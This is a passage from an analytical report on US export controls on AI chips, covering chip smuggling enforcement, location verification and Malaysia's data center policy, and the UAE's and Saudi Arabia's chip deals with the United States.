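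Legal imports might replace some of the loss. King reports that US export licenses cap each customer at 75,000 H200s. An H200 counts as one H100e, so a company that bought its full allowance would get most of the computing power in ByteDance's Malaysian order of about 90,000 H100e. But Beijing has discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips.

### Inspections and chips that report where they are

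BIS checks on exported chips mainly by sending someone to inspect them. It has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in recent years, and the one in Singapore covers most of Southeast Asia. Malaysia alone has 117 data centers, so an officer who visited two a week would need more than a year to see each one once. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in four federal cases with the much smaller budget of the agency that polices the trade. More visits would help, but the replicas in the Super Micro case suggest that inspectors also have to test whether a server works and confirm that it is the one the supplier sold.

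A chip could instead prove roughly where it is. A trusted computer near the data center sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the computer times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a computer in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometers, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip could be in a data hall in Johor but not in China, whose nearest point, on the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. An answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, and about 20 over optical fiber, in which light travels a third slower.

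A fast response proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be busy. The secret key has to stay inside the chip, or a machine in Singapore could respond for a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, but the operator would then have to explain why it had stopped responding, and a replica could never respond.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require sellers to be able to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes three methods in the draft: facility inspections, signals of the kind described above, and company attestations. Attestations are the weakest of the three, because the Super Micro charges center on false statements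 about who would use the servers. In mid-November, senators were considering the act and two other chip bills for the annual defense bill. The act is probably among the three bills that Tim Scott agreed to attach on December 3.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm this.

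In an August 2025 post on Nvidia's blog, its security chief, David Reber, also objected that backdoors and remote off switches in chips would help hackers. That is a serious argument against an off switch, but a location check only needs the chip to sign a message. Nvidia also has a commercial reason for caution. Chinese regulators had questioned it a week before the post about alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and foreign buyers may distrust a product that reports to the US government.

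Nvidia has since weakened the argument that tracking is infeasible. It announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and a year later it decided to make the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. Nvidia announced the requirement days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee. It is not clear whether the requirement covers companies that buy Nvidia chips through server makers, as Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary did and Company-1 allegedly did.

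Location checks would not help count rented chips, because those chips are at the locations listed in their paperwork. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies with headquarters in China, and none would say. ChinaTalk recommends that the US government revive a January 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The November rule doesn't require data centers abroad to report how much computing Chinese companies rent below the threshold.

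## Malaysia: Chinese demand and US conditions

Malaysian regulations don't require data centers to disclose their end users, so there is no official count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent there. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The AI part of that business depends mostly on American chips, and since 2025 the government has been trying to keep both its Chinese customers and its access to the chips.

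### A third of approved investment

Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, but only 55 were operating in November 2026 (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). In the first nine months of 2026, approved data center and cloud investment was RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) across 86 projects. That was 35.2% of all approved investment, Mustaffa reports. In 2021, data center and cloud investment was RM1.25 billion, or 0.4% of the total.

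Data center and cloud approvals slowed before the November US rule. Business Today's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026) puts them at RM95.8 billion in the first half of the year, nearly 44% of the total. That leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, or about 21% of that quarter's approvals. A few very large projects can swing a quarter, so this may not be a trend. But because approvals had already slowed, a weak fourth quarter would not by itself show that the rule had driven investors away.

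The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries in the first nine months of 2026, with RM60.0 billion in approved investment, more than five times its figure for the same months of 2025. China followed with RM38.6 billion and Singapore with RM38.5 billion, according to the investment agency's figures in Astro Awani's *Malaysia catat RM350.4 bilion pelaburan diluluskan pada sembilan bulan pertama 2026*. The split between China and Singapore is imprecise because some Singapore companies, such as DayOne, have Chinese origins. Johor attracted RM99.7 billion, more than any other state.

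The industry employs few people for its size. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) told Parliament that the country's data center task force, set up in 2025, had approved 60 projects in Peninsular Malaysia by November 1, 2026. Four were operating, 13 were under construction and 43 were in planning, according to Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*. MITI estimates that a site needs 800 to 1,200 construction workers per 100 MW for 18 to 36 months, but only one or two permanent staff per megawatt. At that rate, Johor's 1,110 MW of operating capacity would support about 1,100 to 2,200 permanent jobs. Most of the jobs at risk from the US rule are therefore temporary construction jobs at sites that developers have not finished or started.

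### Huawei, export permits and a trade agreement

In May 2025 Malaysia briefly appeared to choose Chinese chips when Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that the country would build a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 servers by 2026. The week before, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. A day after the announcement, Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explanation. MITI then described the system as a private company's project that the government had not endorsed. The announcement had no legal force, but its quick withdrawal showed other operators that using Chinese chips was politically risky.

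Two months later the government adopted its first binding control. Since July 2025, exporters have needed a permit to send high-performance AI chips of US origin out of Malaysia. MITI based the requirement on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which lets it control goods not on the country's export control list. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the requirement followed pressure from Washington.

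Malaysia's permit requirement applies specifically to American chips, so Malaysian law now supports a unilateral US control. This goes further than Singapore, which does not enforce such controls.

Malaysia's permit requirement applies only when a chip leaves the country. It requires no license to import AI chips or rent them out. The Chinese engineers who flew hard drives to a Malaysian data center in March 2025 could do the same today without a permit, because the chips they used stayed in the data center.

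The requirement also took effect about a year after Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips in June 2024, so anyone who re-exported them before July 2025 would not have needed this permit. In November 2026 MITI began checking with customs whether chips had left the country and, if so, whether lawfully. For any re-exports before July 2025, it would probably need to find another offense, such as a false customs declaration.

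The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025, would have gone much further. In the preamble, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, the two governments say they seek "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters". Article 5.2 commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls" of the United States, as quoted by Hector (2025), a Malaysian blogger who opposes the deal. The article also commits the government to help restrict its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List.

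If the agreement were in force, Washington could argue that Malaysia had to align its own rules with the November 2026 limit on remote access. It could also ask Malaysia to restrict dealings with Megaspeed and the six other listed firms. The Malaysian government has so far only given advice on such dealings.

But the agreement is not in force. The Star's *ART only comes into force after Malaysia, US exchange notices, says MITI* (2026) reports that the two countries must first notify each other in writing that they have completed ratification. The agreement then takes effect within 60 days or on a date they agree. On February 20, 2026, before it took effect, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind President Trump's broad tariffs did not authorize them. The agreement had offered Malaysia relief from those tariffs. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*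 reports that the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" in March.

In July, however, Johari said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify the US trade agreement, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). On December 1 he told parliament that the agreement included a commitment to keep US tariffs on Malaysian goods at or below 19%. Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports that Washington is considering an 18% tariff over excess production capacity on top of an existing 10% tariff over forced labor, for a total of 28%.

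Malaysia is therefore asking for the benefit of an agreement it has not ratified, and the United States could raise the agreement's export control clauses in return. The tariff talks run until March 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). The US grace period for existing rentals to Chinese customers ends on February 17, during the talks.

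### November 2026: statements, advice and a possible law

The government's position on Megaspeed changed within eight days. On November 10 Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later he said that if the company had bought chips for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". On November 13 MITI denied that it had cleared Megaspeed, and said that its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring. By November 18 Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

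Johari's remark was a reasonable reading of the law. Malaysia controlled the export of chips, but its law did not stop a company from using imported chips to serve a Chinese customer.

On November 12 he said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. Companies applying to build data centers would have to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many AI chips they bring in. Johari did not say that the law would cover existing data centers or require operators to name the customers who rent their chips. Without those names, the government would not know whether a site was above the US threshold for Chinese-owned customers.

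After BIS released its rule, Johari said that data center operators should comply with it and that he wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that MITI would pass on the requirements to all 117 projects once the US government had officially communicated them. Johari also said "We cannot simply accuse" and asked for evidence of the alleged re-exports.

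On November 24, after the Entity List additions, MITI said that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) would advise operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven listed companies. MITI also pointed out that only two of the three companies listed under Malaysia, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

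| Measure | Date | Legal force in Malaysia | Effect on rentals to Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei-based national AI system | May 2025 | None, withdrawn a day later | None |
| Permit to export US AI chips | July 2025 | Binding | None, unless a chip leaves the country |
| Trade agreement with the US | October 2025 | Signed but not in force | Potentially large if ratified |
| Data center monitoring law | November 12, 2026 | None, still under consideration | None as described, though it would record chips |
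| Minister's call to follow the US rule | November 18, 2026 | None, though BIS can enforce its own rule | Depends on US enforcement |
| Notice on the listed firms | November 24, 2026 | Advice | Covers only the seven companies |

The notice goes further than the US listing, which does not forbid Malaysian landlords to rent space to the seven firms. MITI warned that it would act against anyone who broke the law, but did not name a law that hosting the firms would break. Still, an operator that wants government support for its next project has good reason to follow MIDA's advice.

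That creates a legal problem for operators with assets in China. If one of them cuts off Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and Alibaba sues in China, the operator can't argue that Malaysian law required it to do so, because MIDA only gave advice. A binding order would give it a better defense, although a Chinese court might reject that too.

### Stalled loans and falling shares

Lenders reacted before the rule was public. Banking executives told Teoh by November 13 that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped. They expected delays of up to six months until Washington made its position clear. One said that developers still saw more demand than supply, but that an operator without AI chips had no computing power to sell. Lenders would also avoid any company under US investigation.

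YTL Power, whose parent group rents space to Megaspeed, lost an eighth of its market value, about RM5.5 billion, in the week of November 10. BIS had not yet released the rule, so investors were mainly reacting to the company's exposure to this one customer. The fall is therefore poor evidence of what the rule will cost the rest of the industry.

The most pessimistic forecast comes from a Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data center project and told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance to lock in the price, half of it for Chinese clients. The operators were willing to pay a penalty for electricity they didn't use because the potential profit was larger.

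This is one unnamed person's estimate, and Mustaffa reports no data to support it. But the explanation is plausible, and it makes the forecast less alarming. If operators reserved power partly as a bet on future demand, some of that capacity might never have been used even without the US rule, so canceling it would reduce the planned totals more than the actual business.

Other reports describe a slowdown rather than a collapse. Samuel Tan, who runs a Johor property consultancy, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but has become more selective, and that projects without a clear way to comply could struggle to find funding. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. Chinese companies are still interested in Malaysia. The Star's *Malaysia draws RM9.2bil in indicative investment proposals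 from China* (2026) reports that they made proposals worth RM9.2 billion during Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's trip to Shenzhen that week, though these were indicative and not commitments.

Some operators may avoid most of the damage. Industry sources told Mustaffa that exposure varies because Malaysian data centers also run cloud applications for social media and online shopping. Many of these don't need advanced AI chips, and the US exemption for recommender systems covers some that do. Data centers with American parent companies can keep adding chips without the new license for Malaysia. Johor's data centers are nearly full, so an operator that loses a Chinese tenant may find another tenant if it already has its chips.

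### What an operator can do

An operator with Chinese customers above the threshold has four main choices, and the best one depends on the size of the site.

The operator can apply for a US license. BIS reviews each application individually, and there is no record yet of how long reviews take or how often it approves applications. The operator has to explain who owns its customers, which Malaysian regulations never required it to find out. If BIS refuses, the operator has lost time and still has to find new customers. Operators without an American parent need a license for new chips anyway, so those that want to grow will have to deal with BIS whether or not they serve Chinese customers.

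It can switch to American customers. Large American cloud companies often bring their own servers, so the Malaysian company would become a landlord and earn much less. Megaspeed's agreement with YTL, at $897 million for 96 MW over seven years, works out to about $1.3 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, the 2.6 MW in the example data center would earn about $3.5 million a year. Renting out its 2,048 H100s at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would bring in:

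2,048 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $36 million a year.

The comparison makes the rental business look better than it is, because the operator also has to buy the chips and replace them within several years. A landlord takes less risk and can borrow more easily. But an operator that has already bought its chips can't get that money back by becoming a landlord, and would have to sell them or rent them to non-Chinese customers.

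The operator can limit Chinese use. Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services, and the US threshold is about 760 H100s per data center. Nvidia's limit is stricter for sites with fewer than about 1,550 H100s, since 49% of 1,550 is about 760, and the US threshold is stricter for larger sites. In the example, Nvidia's limit would allow about 1,000 chips for Chinese customers, about 250 more than the US threshold. If the 162 servers above the threshold sat idle, the operator would lose about $1.9 million a month at the same assumed price.

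A limit is practical for a small site, but it can't preserve the Chinese business as a whole. If each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centers rented Chinese customers 94 H100 servers, the most the threshold allows, those servers would draw about 53 MW. The industry's estimate implies that about 700 MW now serves the Chinese market. Much of that capacity doesn't involve advanced AI chips, so the real shortfall is smaller than the two figures suggest, but probably still large.

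An operator can buy Chinese chips and stop depending on Nvidia, but US law might still apply to it. BIS has warned about Huawei's Ascend chips because it believes Huawei probably had them made with American technology and without the necessary license. An operator that used them could end up on the Entity List and lose access to American servers and parts for its other halls. Huawei's chips are also scarce, and customers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. Buying Chinese chips makes most sense for an operator that serves only Chinese companies and has already lost its access to American chips.

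The American route looks safest for most large operators, because they need new chips regularly and lenders prefer customers Washington will not object to. Smaller operators can more easily limit Chinese use and keep their own cloud business. The rule could therefore leave Malaysia with about as many data centers but fewer Malaysian companies selling computing power.

### The argument over compliance in Malaysia

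The government defends compliance mainly as good business. Johari calls AI chips strategic assets and says the US rules will give investors "clear direction". Anwar describes Malaysia as a trading nation that welcomes investment and wants companies to follow the rules. MITI says Malaysia will not let others use it to get around export controls.

The investment figures support them. The United States invested far more in Malaysia than China did in the first nine months of 2026, and American companies supply the chips that the AI data centers need. Compliance also makes BIS's threatened import restrictions less likely. MITI made a similar case for the trade agreement in November 2025. The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025) reports that the ministry called the deal a measured response to US tariffs and said it would protect jobs and exports while fully safeguarding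 Malaysia's sovereignty.

The post on Hector's blog argues that the agreement would end Malaysia's long-standing policy of non-alignment by requiring it to follow US sanctions whether or not they served its interests. It also objects to a clause requiring Malaysia to consult Washington before signing certain digital trade agreements with other countries. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, who was trade minister when Malaysia signed the agreement, acknowledged that it was lopsided, according to Griffith University. He now chairs MIDA, the agency that is advising operators to drop the listed firms.

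The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Hector objects to a treaty that would oblige the Malaysian state to follow US controls. The government's current policy mostly leaves companies to obey a US rule that already applies to their chips, and Malaysia can end that policy without breaking any agreement. The sovereignty objection is therefore strong against the treaty but weaker against a minister's advice to companies that depend on American suppliers.

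Critics have a stronger case on fairness, because even a Malaysian operator that follows every rule has to wait for a license that its American competitors don't need. Malaysia's government has not emphasized this in public, perhaps because it is also negotiating over tariffs.

The monitoring law could serve both sides if it covered customers as well as chips. Malaysia could then check Washington's claims against its own records, which it can't do now, and learn who uses its electricity without relying on foreign investigators. But a register of Chinese customers would also be useful to BIS. Parliament would have to decide whether Malaysian officials could share it, and Chinese companies might rent elsewhere if sharing were allowed.

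## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: chips in return for alignment

Malaysia is still trying to keep both its Chinese customers and its American chips. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 faced much the same choice in 2023 and chose the chips. It promised to remove its Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese shareholdings, and since July 2026 it has been able to buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license. Saudi Arabia has offered the US a similar deal but has so far received less.

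### G42's break with China

G42 builds data centers and AI models, and its subsidiary Core42 rents out cloud computing. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a brother of the UAE's president. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Tahnoon is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairs its sovereign wealth fund. When US officials approve a sale to G42, the buyer is therefore a company chaired by a senior UAE official.

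Until 2023, G42 used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In the most serious allegation against the company, Middle East Eye, citing the Financial Times, reports that US agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of two Chinese air-to-air missiles. The technology reportedly included software to optimize the missiles' flight. The sources are anonymous and the intelligence is not public.

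In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, quotes a second report, a Wall Street Journal account of intercepted communications. They reportedly showed that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. G42 would not have to know about such a plan, and better security at its data centers might stop it. Better security would not be enough if the missile allegation is true, because in that case G42 itself passed the technology on.

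In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not otherwise keep its American partners. Two months later G42 said it had sold its holdings in China. Inspectors can confirm that a Huawei server has been removed, and share registers list a company's owners, but it is much harder to check whether engineers still talk to former colleagues.

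Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding agreement giving the US and UAE governments assurances about security. The arrangement made Microsoft a kind of supervisor, with a commercial reason to watch its partner and the power to withhold its technology. But Microsoft had less control over chips that G42 might buy directly from Nvidia, and the Emirati government wanted direct purchases. In April 2025, *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson 2025) warned the new administration to be wary of the UAE's growing efforts to court it for more chips.

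### Five gigawatts planned, two buildings finished

On May 15, 2025, the US and UAE presidents unveiled the first phase of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States and said G42 would lead a consortium with American partners.

Under the deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said the data centers the UAE financed in the United States would be "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* also reports that the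 UAE committed to align its national security regulations further with American ones. Sources told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Construction began in 2025, but the chips did not arrive quickly. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that US officials were weighing whether to sell chips directly to a company that Sheikh Tahnoon controlled, because they feared that China could gain access to the technology.

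In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and for Saudi Arabia's Humain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) calculates that this would fill a 100 MW data center in each country. The department reportedly acted only after pressing the UAE to honor its investment pledges. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. Still, at the B200's 36,000 TPP, its approval was large by the standards of earlier policy:

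35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE 790 million TPP through 2027, before any extra allowance for vetted data centers. A single license for one company exceeded that limit by about 60%. According to Just Security, G42 had received only a first batch of chips, of unstated size, by July 2026.

Based on the same figures, the campus needs roughly 35,000 chips per 100 MW, or about 2.9 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

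| Project | Power | Blackwell chips it could hold | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 70,000 | Two buildings complete |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 350,000 | Under construction |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 1.75 million | Planned, probably at several sites |
| Separate site in Ajman | 100 MW | 35,000 | Close to delivery |

Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were finished. That does not mean the cluster is running, and the chips approved in 2025 would fill only half of the 200 MW. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Filling the campus would take three and a half years even at 500,000 chips a year.

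### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile concerns, to A:5. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the license requirement for AI chips but exempts a list of approved recipients. Leaving D:4 would ordinarily have ended the requirement across the whole country, because BIS was enforcing it only for certain D groups and for companies with Chinese parents.

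| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization (military items, satellites, some industrial goods) |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Approved |
| G42 and Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 | Not approved |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Approved |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License, which BIS intends to review favorably | Not approved |
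| Other companies, including state-owned ones | License | Not approved |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes this as an approval framework for particular entities. A Dubai start-up or an Emirati university that is not a government agency gained little new access to chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also thinks the practical benefits for some companies may be smaller than headlines suggested.

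A company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense or Energy departments, which vote on the Entity List. BIS says it will weigh each applicant's compliance record case by case.

The final recipient and every end user of a shipment must be on the list. G42 can probably still rent its chips to organizations that are not on the list, because BIS has long regarded a cloud customer as buying a service. A bank in Cairo that rents time on G42's servers receives no chip, so it is probably not an end user of one.

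BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons for easing export controls on the UAE. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the war against Iran that began in February 2026. The rule adds that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, has invested over $1 trillion in the United States, hosts a BIS export control officer and runs a working export control system. Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, said the decision recognized that system, according to Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*.

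The war seems to explain the timing best. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the war began and pointed to India, which gained trade benefits after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. A country's help in a war is weak evidence that a data center there is secure, as Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected at the time.

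### What still binds G42 and Core42

Under the rule, the approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after it began, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again. UAE officials have indicated that G42 plans to become one, with mostly American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The rule does not explain what makes a company American, and this matters outside the UAE too. Under the November 2026 rule, a company with its head office or ultimate parent in the United States can send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore without the new license for those countries. G42 might get that exemption if it moved its head office to the United States, but its position would be less clear if it stayed in Abu Dhabi and only sold a majority of its shares to American funds.

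The July rule also keeps the license requirements that depend on who will use an item and for what. One of them limits remote access for Chinese-owned customers, so it applies to G42 despite G42's approval. G42 can still serve such customers below the threshold, which would be about 334 chips out of 350,000 at Stargate UAE's full size.

Before July, the Commerce Department controlled G42 more directly. It attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the 2025 approvals, and Just Security reports that the licenses limited Chinese remote access. New shipments to G42 don't need a license, so they don't carry those conditions. The conditions may still apply to chips that arrived earlier, since BIS can hold a buyer to the license terms under which it received them. In that case, identical servers in one building could be subject to different rules.

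G42's own controls, which it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, include customer screening and restrictions on physical access to the data centers and network access to the machines. Customer screening is meant to find Chinese parent companies behind customers such as a Dubai subsidiary. Physical controls make it harder to remove a server or replace it with a replica. Network controls limit who can log in and what they can copy out, which matters most for OpenAI and other American developers whose model weights may be stored on the machines.

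It is less clear who checks that the controls work. BIS has its officer in the UAE, Microsoft has its own agreement with G42, and Nvidia now requires foreign cloud companies to run software that reports where its chips are. The July rule names no outside auditor and requires no public report on G42's compliance, so G42's customers and foreign governments have to rely on BIS or on G42's own account. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the new status will strengthen AI security and has called some commentary on it inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

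The expiry date gives Washington leverage until April. After that, its leverage depends on what BIS does. A license requirement would let officials reconsider G42 each time it wants more chips. If BIS makes the approval permanent, officials would have to take the company off the list to stop a sale, which would be a much more hostile act toward a military partner than refusing a license.

### MGX, World Liberty Financial and Senator Warren

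Much of the criticism concerns money. Firms linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought a 49% stake, worth about $500 million, in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by President Trump's family. MGX, also linked to Tahnoon, then used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives, usually in short-term government debt, and keeps the interest. At an assumed 4% interest rate, $2 billion of tokens would earn the issuer $80 million a year as long as nobody redeemed them.

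Warren called the July rule a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). She said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty stake, and she demanded testimony from the commerce secretary and the head of BIS. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman from California, said it looked like a possible illegal "pay-to-play scheme".

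The White House denies any conflict of interest and says that a trust managed by Trump's children holds the president's assets. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, notes that nothing in the rule shows that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty influenced the decision.

The order of events fits Warren's suspicion, but it also fits other explanations. The UAE had been asking for chips for years, and the upgrade came five months into a war in which it had helped the United States. The war explains the single sentence about MGX less convincingly. BIS did not explain why it promised MGX favorable reviews by name but left it off the approved list. MGX is an investment firm that backs AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may simply want to finance data centers. A trust run by the president's children does little to answer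 the charge, because the family still benefits from World Liberty's business.

In her August letter, Warren also argued on security grounds that every other country in A:5 belongs to at least one of the international groups that coordinate export controls, while the UAE belongs to none. The rule's table supports the claim about the UAE, which is marked in the A:5 column but in none of the four columns for those groups. The letter also cites the UAE's history as a transit point for goods diverted to China and the Middle East, and a Politico report that the administration overruled career staff. These points are stronger than the allegation about motive because they would matter even if no money had changed hands.

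The letter overstates the rule when it says G42 received license-free access to AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology". The rule approves G42 for advanced computing items only.

In July, Just Security raised perhaps the most important objection, that the rule removed the limits on Chinese access to data centers in the UAE when it removed the licenses. That was largely right at the time. Since November 19, the worldwide limit on remote access has closed most of the gap for large users, though BIS reviews applications case by case and the earlier licenses may have been stricter. Just Security also writes that G42 can now build data centers abroad with these chips, but the approval covers only shipments to and within the UAE.

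Supporters reply that countries will buy AI hardware from someone. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that letting the UAE buy the chips was a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). G42's removal of Huawei equipment is some evidence for this view. But G42 removed the equipment while it still needed American approval for each chip purchase, so the removal is better evidence for keeping the license requirement than for dropping it.

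The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections makes a formal investigation more likely. They take control of both houses of Congress in January, three months before G42's approval expires.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4, so Humain still needs licenses for advanced chips. It has approval for 35,000 Blackwell chips, about 6% of the 600,000 it had said it would buy over three years. At least some of the chips arrived in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them, according to Just Security.

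In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers in the kingdom and to build more than 6 GW of capacity. The company said it was on schedule despite the war. If a gigawatt costs as much in Riyadh as at Stargate UAE, 6 GW would cost $180 billion. The initial $2.5 billion would pay for only about 83 MW, though Humain has the sovereign wealth fund behind it and can raise more.

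Humain has promised not to buy equipment from Huawei. The promise binds only Humain, and other Saudi organizations have kept their Chinese partners. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, Alibaba Cloud has a joint venture with the Saudi telecom group stc, and the state oil company Aramco ran a DeepSeek model in its Dammam data center in early 2025.

Some of these links are riskier for Washington than others. A company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers doesn't give anyone in China access to those servers. Huawei's cloud region runs on separate hardware, so it is mainly a commercial rival to American cloud companies. The greatest risk would come from a Saudi organization that shares staff, buildings or networks between its Chinese and American systems. Humain's promise about Huawei covers its own data centers but not those of its Saudi customers and partners.

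The UAE's upgrade has made it harder to defend treating the two countries differently. Both are investing heavily in American technology and have accepted limits on Chinese suppliers, and Iran has threatened the whole region. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment. If BIS agreed, the case-by-case approach now used for Humain would no longer apply to most of the region's large buyers.

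### The draft Global AI Hub Law

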